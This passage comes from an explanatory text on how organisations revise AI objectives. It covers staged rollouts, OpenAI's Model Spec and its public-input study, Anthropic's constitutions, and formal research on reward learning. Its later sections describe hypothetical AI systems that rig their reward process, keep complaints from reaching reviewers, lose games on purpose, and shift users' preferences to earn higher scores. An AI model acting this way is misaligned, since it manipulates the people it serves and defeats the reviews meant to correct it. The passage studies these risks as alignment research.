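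The size of each stage determines which harms people can notice. If a revision seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including no cases. A trial needs about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A clean result from a small first stage is therefore a reason to try a larger stage, but not to release the revision to everyone.

The plan below is for a hospital that wants to change its target from total cost to chronic conditions. The expected percentages in the first row come from Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, and the other details are invented.

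| Stage | Who chooses patients | Expected result | Reason to stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | Nobody; the hospital only rescores past cases | The top group's share of chronic conditions rises from 10.5% to 14.8%, and its share of avoidable costs stays near 18% | Its share of avoidable costs falls below 17% |
| Three months side by side | The old formula | Doctors judge that patients only on the new list need more help than patients only on the old one | Doctors judge the opposite in most pairs of records |
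| One year at five clinics | The new formula | Emergency visits among high-risk patients fall relative to other clinics | Emergency visits rise by 10% relative to other clinics |
| All clinics | The new formula | The results from the five clinics continue | Results have not matched the trial after one year |

The last row gives a date as well as a sign of failure, so that a disappointing revision can't stay in place by default. The hospital should also choose who can order a reversal, preferably someone who did not design the new formula. The *Playbook* recommends that a senior executive take responsibility for an organisation's algorithms and work with a diverse committee. One health plan that its authors worked with included patients on such a committee. Staff also need a way to report problems without risking their jobs.

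Restoring a saved copy of the old system does not undo every effect of a change. Patients may have lost months of care, and creators may have rebuilt their businesses around the new ranking. The hospital could reduce the harm by letting current patients keep their places for the rest of the year and using the new formula only for places that open up.

The organisation should continue to calculate the old measure after release. It may become more informative, because nobody is optimising it any more. A moderate fall may be what the organisation expected, but a much larger one could indicate a software fault or a side effect, so the changelog should state the expected size of the fall, not only its direction. If Facebook had predicted a 5% fall in time spent, for example, a 15% fall would have needed an explanation.

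If no version of the measure is good enough, the *Playbook* recommends suspending or abandoning the algorithm. The hospital would still need to allocate its places, and doctors working without a score might be no fairer. The hospital should test doctors' unaided decisions on the same records before assuming that dropping the algorithm is the safe choice.

### Judging a revision when the yardstick has changed

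A new system will usually look better than the old one when judged by the new system's objective. In the hospital experiment, algorithms were trained to predict total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions, and each did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. A company that replaced one of these algorithms with another could therefore truthfully announce an improvement on its new measure.

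A fairer comparison scores both systems on both objectives. If the new system is better on both, the decision is easy. Otherwise, the comparison shows what people would have to give up. Replacing total cost with chronic conditions loses 4.4 points of total spending and gains 4.3 points of chronic conditions. If the hospital combines the two in a weighted sum, the revision is an improvement only if a point of chronic conditions is worth more than

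$$\frac{16.5-12.1}{14.8-10.5} = \frac{4.4}{4.3} \approx 1.02$$

points of total spending. If the hospital cares about avoidable spending instead, the loss is only 0.5 points, so the threshold falls to about 0.12. The data can't determine how much chronic illness should count, but they show that people who disagree about it might still support the same revision.

The next step is to test the revision on a third measure that neither system was trained to raise. Blood pressure and blood sugar would be good choices for the hospital because they reflect health more directly than spending does. The 84% reduction in excess chronic conditions is a less independent test, since the revised index included a prediction of health, but it is still good evidence that the revision corrected the fault the audit found. To learn whether it also corrected the underlying problem, researchers would want to check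 whether the gaps in blood pressure and diabetes shrank too.

Even with a perfect measure of illness, a hospital would not know which patients to choose for the program. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments. A hospital could test this assumption with patients whom only one of the formulas selects. If there are 300 places for 600 such patients, it could allocate the places by lottery and compare everyone's health a year later. The difference between lottery winners and losers on each formula's list would show how much the program helped those patients, and the better formula is the one whose patients gain more.

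When the goal is satisfaction or well-being, the test has to include the people affected. They can compare outputs from the two systems without knowing which is which, as Milli and colleagues' participants did when they rated a mixture of tweets. Short-term ratings may not be enough. Facebook aimed to improve people's lives, so it needed to ask the same people about their well-being before the change and several months later, and compare their answers with those of people whose ranking had stayed the same.

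These tests will sometimes conflict. A new ranking might leave people more satisfied with what they see but less willing to listen to their opponents. The organisation should then report both results, say which one it favoured and why, and include the conflict in the next review.

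## Changing a written specification with public input

Developers of language models set out much of the objective in a written specification, then turn that text into training data and tests. They use text because no variable tells a chatbot to be frank about a weak business plan and gentle with someone in distress. A hospital, by contrast, can switch its algorithm from predicting cost to predicting chronic conditions by changing one variable. Developers revise a language model's written objective by editing the specification, and anyone who can read it can suggest an edit.

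### Why the objective is in prose

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. It later grew to about 28,000 words, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a much shorter rule, "be helpful and safe". A more intelligent model can solve a mathematics problem without detailed guidance because the problem has a right answer, but intelligence doesn't settle how far a chatbot should help with something risky, since informed people weigh freedom and harm differently. In Dobbe and colleagues' terms, many of these questions are normatively indeterminate, and people have to agree on an answer. With only the short rule, the model would in effect choose the answer, and people would have no specific sentence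 to object to.

A detailed text also lets readers tell whether a surprising reply is a fault or what OpenAI intended, and it gives lawyers, researchers and product managers the same paragraph to argue over. A model has little information beyond the current conversation, so it can't check who the user is or what they will do with an answer. A rule can make its behavior more predictable in such cases. Some rules compensate for weak models and later become unnecessary. For example, OpenAI once told its models to show their working on hard calculations, but newer ones learn this through reinforcement learning.

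Each rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has one of five levels of authority. Root rules, such as the ban on detailed instructions for making weapons, apply in every conversation. OpenAI can override system-level rules in messages to the model that users may never see, for example to treat adults and teenagers differently. Outside developers can override rules at the third level, users can override those at the fourth by asking, and context can override those at the fifth, called guidelines. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

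### Turning sentences into scores

According to the Future of Life Institute, human raters use the Model Spec as a rule book when they compare answers, and their choices become training data. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to consider the Model Spec before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

In 2022, Anthropic introduced another method, Constitutional AI. A model criticises its own answers against written principles and rewrites them, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices become the preference labels for a round of reinforcement learning. A principle can therefore affect thousands of comparisons without a person making each one.

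*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) divides OpenAI's Model Spec into 225 clauses and tests them with 596 short conversations. In one conversation, a bot is set up to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. Under a short rubric, anything other than one haiku fails. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

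GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, the highest result. Two later models scored 84% and 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so part of its lead may come from judging its own replies by its own interpretation of the rules. Guo and Wolfe checked the rubrics against replies that people had labelled, which should catch obvious errors but might not reveal such a bias. They also note that they judged older models by rules that didn't exist when OpenAI trained them. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from changes in the rules.

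A written specification can be unclear. Anthropic fellows led a project that generated more than 300,000 queries that set principles in such specifications against one another. The researchers found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguous passages. Two raters, or two grading models, can follow the same specification faithfully and prefer different answers.

### How OpenAI revises the text

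Anyone who works at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text. The public can send feedback but has no vote.

Most changes start when users or critics report a confusing rule or a bad answer, when staff find an ambiguity during testing, or when the company changes a safety policy or releases a product that the old text didn't cover. The dated entries below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

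| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for agents that act on a user's behalf; a new top level of authority; edits from public input |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania; a section on protecting users' ties to other people |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer rules on relationships with teenagers and on false premises; a section on being clear about the model's abilities; removal of guidance for older models |

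Few of these changes began with a public vote or survey. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) credits expert guidance for the December principles. Relying on experts seems reasonable where the dispute is about what harms teenagers, since specialists may know things that a general sample of the public doesn't.

OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of its current models. This gives training a target while keeping the text close enough to the current product to guide the people using it. Sometimes OpenAI changes a model or releases a product before it updates the text. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to users in distress, more than three weeks before it expanded the related guidance in the Spec. It also added the September rules for agents after releasing ChatGPT Agent.

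More often, training lags behind the text because engineers have to produce new data and train a model on it after an edit. Training can also accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, as it did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. No set of training examples covers every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for a reason that doesn't hold in other situations.

When a model's behavior conflicts with the specification, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and changes one or the other. Changing the text is sometimes right, because a model's answer can show that a rule was badly drafted. But it is also easier than changing the model, and a company that did it too often would end up with a specification that merely described its models. Outsiders can check for this in the public changelog, but they have to look for themselves because OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model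 Spec* (2025) that it would stop announcing every update in a blog post.

### A thousand people rank the answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the company's largest reported test of public input on the Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

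Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. Each prompt came with four possible responses. OpenAI generated three to represent a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four responses, gave their reasons, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

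The Model Spec contains no rankings, so OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker to compare these rankings with the Spec. This reasoning model read the Spec and ranked the same four responses by how well they fit the text. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average.

Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on the limits of acceptable speech, in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To sort the conversations by subject, GPT-5 Thinking rated how relevant each one was to each section of the Spec, so the same model helped determine both whether there was a disagreement and what it was about.

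The 80% is harder to interpret than it looks. Four responses form six pairs, and two random rankings would agree on three of them on average. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, 80% is well above the 50% that chance would produce. But the figure also depends on how much participants agree with one another. For $m$ pairs, let $q_j$ be the share of people who choose the more popular response in pair $j$. No single set of rules can then agree with people more often than

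$$A_{\max}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j$$

Average agreement between participants and the Spec can be the same whether the Spec has a few bad rules or the public wants different things. Suppose participants are unanimous on every pair and the Spec matches them on 80% of pairs. Better rules could raise agreement to 100%. Now suppose participants split 80 to 20 on every pair and the Spec always favours the majority. Agreement is again 80%, but no edit can raise it, and the same fifth of the public may lose every time.

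The ranker's rankings may also match people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI notes that it had earlier trained the ranker on human preference data, which probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules. Running the same ranker without the Spec, or with an altered one, would show how much of the 80% agreement comes from the Spec.

### Drafting a rule from people's choices

Even when rankings reveal a clear disagreement, they don't show how to word a new rule. Someone who ranks a blunt answer first may want bluntness everywhere, or only in answers about conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into edits.

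In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the text. The Model Spec Ranker then ranked the responses again under each proposal, and the system kept the proposals that raised agreement with participants. OpenAI gave the reasoning model large batches of conversations to reveal broad patterns, and single conversations to reveal subtler problems. The proposals from the two approaches overlapped substantially.

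In the researcher-led version, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted the edits. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each edit's intent, contradicted it or didn't address it. In one conversation, the researcher noticed, and the automated system missed, that participants would have wanted the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read explanations from a million people, and another researcher might draft different rules from the same thousand people's explanations.

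It would be sensible for software to find clusters of disagreement and for people to write the rules. The written explanations help because they can show why two people chose the same answer. OpenAI has also released CoVal, an experimental dataset that pairs prompts with criteria written by members of the public, to identify the values behind their disagreements. These criteria might show, for instance, that people who prefer a cautious answer are worried about accuracy rather than the subject itself.

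### What changed in the Model Spec

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It separated clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It considered the public's preferences alongside its safety policy, product plans and risks that the data couldn't show. It also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to high-authority rules.

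According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report on the study, one accepted change clarified the rule on political content. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* allowed "general persuasive political content", including support for or criticism of a particular politician, as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. By October, OpenAI had changed this to content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its subject. Both versions include an example in which the model writes a speech in favour of Candidate X at a user's request. The edit makes it clearer that the rule depends on the content's audience rather than its subject, but it permits little that the old rule forbade.

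OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular people, and LLMBase reports that the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, says this request matched what OpenAI already intended, but the company postponed it until it had done more research and product work on safeguards.

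The October text reflects both decisions. It still tells the model not to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In the example, the model now offers to help with an untargeted letter, whereas in April it simply refused. OpenAI had by then adopted a general policy of offering safe alternatives, so this change may not have resulted from public input.

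The default against erotica also stayed, but it now has less authority than the rule against targeted political persuasion. In April both rules were at the "platform" level, which ranked equally with system messages. In September OpenAI renamed that level "root" and put it above system messages. In the October text, the rule on political targeting is at the root level and the rule on erotica is one step lower, at the system level. OpenAI can therefore allow erotica in a particular product with a system message, without editing the Spec, but it can't do the same for targeted political persuasion.

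The October text also adds an example in which a user asks for a paragraph criticising "conversion therapy", and the model writes it. This addresses one of the gaps the study found, criticism of pseudoscience, but OpenAI credits public input for "several other improvements" without listing them, so it is only a guess that the study led to this example. A changelog with the source of each edit would let participants see what their answers had changed.

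### When agreement becomes the target

The automated version used agreement with participants' rankings to choose which edits to keep. This turned agreement from a measure of how well the Spec reflected the public into a target, which makes it a proxy like any other. Keeping the highest-scoring edit is also a form of best-of-$n$ selection, which carries the risk of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

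For example, suppose a specification bans tailored political persuasion. Suppose also that 5% of all comparisons are between a tailored letter and an untargeted one, and that 70% of participants prefer the tailored letter. The ban would match participants' choices in 30% of those comparisons, and permission would match them in 70%. Lifting the ban would raise overall agreement by 2 percentage points, so an automated system would keep the edit. The gain would be the same whether one person sent one letter or a campaign sent ten million, because participants judged only the answers they were shown.

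An edit could also raise agreement without changing how people understand the Spec. OpenAI warns that the automated results depend on how the underlying model interprets the Spec. For example, adding "generally" to a rule might shift GPT-5 Thinking's rankings in the desired direction while human raters read the rule as before. If OpenAI then trained a model on those raters' ratings, the edit would not change the model's behavior. Testing the edit with another company's model, or on participants and prompts not used in drafting, would help detect this.

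Majority preferences are easier to satisfy than minority ones. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% want another, a rule that serves the 60% raises agreement, even if the minority would suffer much more from it. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and leaves disagreement among participants to future research.

The most direct remedy is to show people the proposed wording, explain its likely consequences and ask whether it is what they meant. OpenAI did not do this with the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misread participants' intentions. It also lists as a limitation that people judged each behavior in isolation. For example, they could support erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. Showing people the rules is feasible at this scale. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that participants in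 earlier pilot studies, which also involved around 1,000 people, reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior.

The agreement rate is still useful, though more for finding disputes than for choosing between edits. OpenAI used it to find three areas where the public's choices diverged from its rules, and reading 28,000 words of policy would probably have been a worse use of participants' time.

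### Anthropic's constitutions

In May 2023, Anthropic published its constitution, which had 58 principles in about 1,200 words. The company drew on the UN's Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, rules from Google DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, non-Western perspectives and its own research. One principle is to choose the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood".

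A short list like this leaves most conflicts between its principles unresolved. Freedom and equality can favour different answers, and the Future of Life Institute objects that the model then decides how to balance them. OpenAI's much longer document resolves more of these conflicts in advance, but it has many more sentences to maintain. The institute also complained in 2025 that outsiders couldn't tell which version Anthropic was using, or how much it affected Claude compared with other kinds of training. Anthropic had made no public commitment to share updates. The 2023 list was still the only public version then, but Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026.

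Anthropic experimented with public drafting well before OpenAI's 2025 study. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used the online voting platform Polis and aimed for a sample that represented the country by age, gender, income and geography.

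Participants in Anthropic's experiment considered rules, so their answers needed less interpretation before going into a constitution, while participants in OpenAI's experiment considered responses and could see what a chatbot might actually write. People may endorse a rule such as "be impartial" but dislike the impartial answer, or like an answer but reject the rule that would produce it. Asking the same group about both, and letting them revise either, would come closer to reflective equilibrium than either experiment did.

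For most large developers, the public had no comparable text to revise. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for the main models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to include a specification in their report on a model, covering the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics the model should refuse and its system prompt. The code's requirements don't give the public a part in changing the specification.

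### Who has the last word

Critics can fairly say that OpenAI controlled every stage of its study. The company chose the prompts, generated the answers, built the ranker, interpreted the disagreements and decided what to change. It made a small clarification and turned down two requests that had wide support. Its reviewers also have interests that the public doesn't share, since one of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Consulting a thousand people without giving them a vote falls well short of the Model Spec's commitment that "humanity should be in control" of how people shape AI behavior.

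OpenAI replies that it has to answer for risks the sample couldn't see. A participant reading one persuasive letter can't tell whether the model can recognise a manipulative request, or what would happen if thousands of campaigns used the model. The people who would receive those letters also didn't rank them. A binding vote would have doubtful authority too, because OpenAI selected about 1,000 English readers and asked them about examples it chose, while its products serve hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to let that group decide for them.

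The reply is persuasive on political targeting, because the danger comes from scale, which the study didn't measure, and an election can't be rerun if the decision turns out badly. The reply is weaker on erotica, where OpenAI agreed with the request in principle. The October text repeats the April sentence saying that the company was exploring a "grown-up mode" and gives no date for a decision. By deferring a popular request indefinitely, a company can refuse it without having to defend the refusal.

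Risks that the public doesn't know about justify a veto only until the public learns of them. OpenAI could describe the danger of mass persuasion to a new group, let its members question experts who disagree, and ask again whether they want the change. If they changed their minds, the veto would have public support. If they understood the danger and still wanted the change, the remaining dispute would be about how much risk to accept for how much freedom, and OpenAI's staff have no special expertise on that question. The company might still refuse because it would bear some of the legal blame, but it would have to give that as the reason.

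OpenAI published its data and the limits of its methods, which lets other researchers repeat the analysis with a different ranker. It could also publish the wording of each popular proposal it rejected and the date when it will reconsider that proposal, while keeping the final decision.

OpenAI also wants the Spec to change with experience "without turning into an unstable moving target". It could consult the public continuously but change the root rules rarely, on announced dates, and adjust defaults for tone and format more often. A mistake in one of those defaults does less harm than a mistake in a root rule, which nobody outside the company can override, because users can change the default themselves.

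## Keeping the system from steering the revision

AI models already help revise their own objectives, as when OpenAI used them to draft and score edits to the Model Spec. Nothing suggests that any of them steered the result. But a system whose future score depends on a review can raise that score by influencing the review, as advertisers or organised users might also try to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regular reviews doesn't cover this case, because they assume that the person can always change the proxy.

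A system might influence the evidence a review relies on, or it might change what the people in the review want. If it can plan ahead, it might also have a reason to resist the revision itself.

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already trying to maximise it. Its running example is a child whose only decision is which parent to ask about a career, and who treats that parent's answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor", because succeeding as a doctor is harder.

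Let $h$ be the complete history of an agent's actions and observations, $\pi$ its policy, $\xi$ its initial beliefs about the world, and $\rho$ the process that turns a history into a reward function $R$. On average, the agent can expect to end up with this reward function:

$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy the agent could follow, at every stage of the history, and riggable otherwise.

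A stricter requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

Whether the child's process meets these definitions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

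| The child's beliefs | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
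| The mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact. When all four combinations are possible, the child can't improve the odds, but the parents may disagree, and then the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. In that case, no fact about the world makes one career correct, so the process is influenceable. In the last row, the child appears to be asking for advice but is choosing a career.

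A riggable process can even make an agent act in a way that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because the 9 points left after the penalty are more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But the child would have done better to avoid the penalty, whether judged as a banker or as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would lead to a sacrifice like this under some relabelling of its reward functions.

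A video service would have the same problem if it let its recommender choose which viewers to survey about the objective. Heavy viewers might favour minutes watched, and occasional viewers quality. A recommender that would score better on minutes could then benefit from sending the survey to heavy viewers, even if every answer were honest.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. But before the coin lands, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins.

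The swap reverses the purpose of the game but leaves each reward function with a probability of one half. The average outcome of the learning process doesn't change, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still make the swap, because losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

A company could miss similar manipulation if it checked only whether its reviews were balanced overall. If a system made reviewers lenient about the tasks it did badly and strict about the tasks it did well, the average verdict might not change.

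Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function. This is only limited reassurance, because the counterpart can use reward functions that neither parent would have suggested. For the child who thinks all four combinations are equally likely, the paper's counterpart assigns one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward if both parents would say banker.

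### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward function on what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. They compare three instructions, each telling an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't affect the reward. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. The third refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

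They tested the idea on a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. One square north of the start is money, worth 10 to a banker, and one square south is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent's reward is the average of the two careers' rewards until it visits a parent, when it adopts that parent's answer for good. A counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give if it went straight to her.

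| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Its reward | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
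| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone planning a review. The agent could predict the answer, but as long as it didn't ask, the money still counted for half of its banker value. Its expected reward for avoiding the question was therefore 4.9. The equivalent in a company would be a system that did better by keeping a complaint from reaching a reviewer.

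The third row is weaker evidence for the remedy because Armstrong and colleagues scored both agents by the mother's answer, the criterion they had given the counterfactual agent. If the father's answer had been right, the standard agent would have done better. The first two rows don't have this problem. In the first, the walk to the mother was pointless for either career, and in the second, both parents agreed.

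The remedy has serious drawbacks. Designers have to decide in advance whose hypothetical answer counts, and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while the system is running will "almost certainly be riggable". The answers people would have given without the system also leave out what they learned from using it. Many users objected to GPT-4o's flattery only after they had experienced it, and a good review needs to include their views. A developer who wants to keep revising an objective therefore has to accept some riggability and try to make it hard to exploit.

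### Changing what people want

Even if a system can't choose whom reviewers ask, it may change what those people say. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the usual model of reinforcement learning to include this influence. At each step $t$, the person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$: her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges the system. The system's action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world $s_t$ and her cognitive state. The same action may then earn a different reward because the person judging it has changed.

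Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. A system that optimises his reactions at the time maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is its horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, exposing him at every step scores $100(H-2)$.

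| Horizon | Total score from exposing Bob at every step |
|---|---|
| 1 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 10 | 800 |

With any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob. His initial objection counts only once, and the system can outweigh it by making him easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for preferences that can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to cause the change.

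Recommenders that use reinforcement learning are close to this model, because each click reflects what the viewer wants at that moment. Raising Bob's initial penalty wouldn't solve the problem, because if the original Bob could exaggerate his dislike to protect himself, the converted Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm, and each could keep raising his claim without limit to outweigh the other's.

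### Keeping people as they were

An alternative is to learn what people want at the start and ignore any later change. The system then maximises the same sum with $\theta_0$, the person's initial state, in place of $\theta_t$. If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system doesn't steer him towards them.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and even to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its objective from a patient, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even though Charlie might otherwise have come to question them.

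Retraining the system on newer preferences may not help. Because the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely say he wants more of the same when asked again. A developer who reviews the objective every six months could get the same answer each time and wrongly conclude that the objective had been right all along.

A system that acts on people's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he then hates living as a poet. If the assistant follows his original ambition, it will push him into that life and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new preferences.

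### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise when preferences can change.

| Definition | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections entirely, so converting Bob pays even with a horizon of 1 |
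| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks those preferences in, or sacrifices later happiness to them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | May allow the system to do little or nothing |
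| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it may drive people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may judge the system worse than no system | May allow only inaction |

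All eight either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD is the most careful. It permits influence if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without the system. Its second requirement is that no other policy could make one version better off without making another worse off. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

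Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same mathematical structure as Bob's, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired person into becoming an energetic one. Many people would welcome that influence. If the numbers are the same in both examples, no formula that uses only those numbers, however ingenious, can permit one and forbid the other.

These toy examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows a person's preferences and how they will change. This assumption doesn't weaken their negative result, because the problem would be harder without it. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

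### Does Constructive Alignment escape the dilemma?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so developers should govern that influence. They would let a system improve its estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
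- Reflective endorsement requires the person to approve of the whole course of events when looking back.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences move compared with a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty keeps a person's options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because Kanwal and Tran judge events by the person's preferences at the end, and by then the converted Bob is delighted. The final-reward definition has the same weakness. Inner coherence may not protect him either, because a system can reduce conflict between someone's habits and values by eroding the values as well as by changing the habits.

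Bounded influence does restrict the system, but how much depends on the limit. If the limit is zero and the baseline is no intervention, the system can't change Bob at all, but the personal trainer can't help anyone either. A looser limit has a different flaw, because Kanwal and Tran compare average preferences across possible courses of events. Suppose Bob's original state counts as 0, his converted state as 1, and the limit at each step is 0.2. A policy with a 20% chance of fully converting him would stay within that limit, and the constraint would allow it as long as the total over time also stayed within its budget.

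Epistemic integrity is the real improvement, because it forbids the system from spreading the conspiracy theories if they are false, however much Bob would enjoy them once converted. This distinguishes Bob's case from that of the trainer's client, which the eight definitions couldn't do unless someone chose the right preferences. But the constraint covers only factual errors, and creators can gradually come to judge their own videos by minutes watched without acquiring any false beliefs.

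Constructive Alignment therefore reduces the dilemma but doesn't resolve it. Kanwal and Tran accept that alignment remains underdetermined until people decide which changes count as improvements, and they leave the limits, baselines and measures open. Their framework would at least give reviewers specific numbers to dispute. It also separates the system's actions from the design of the interface, which the company controls, so the company couldn't blame its algorithm for the effects of its own menus and notifications.

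### Why a system might protect its objective

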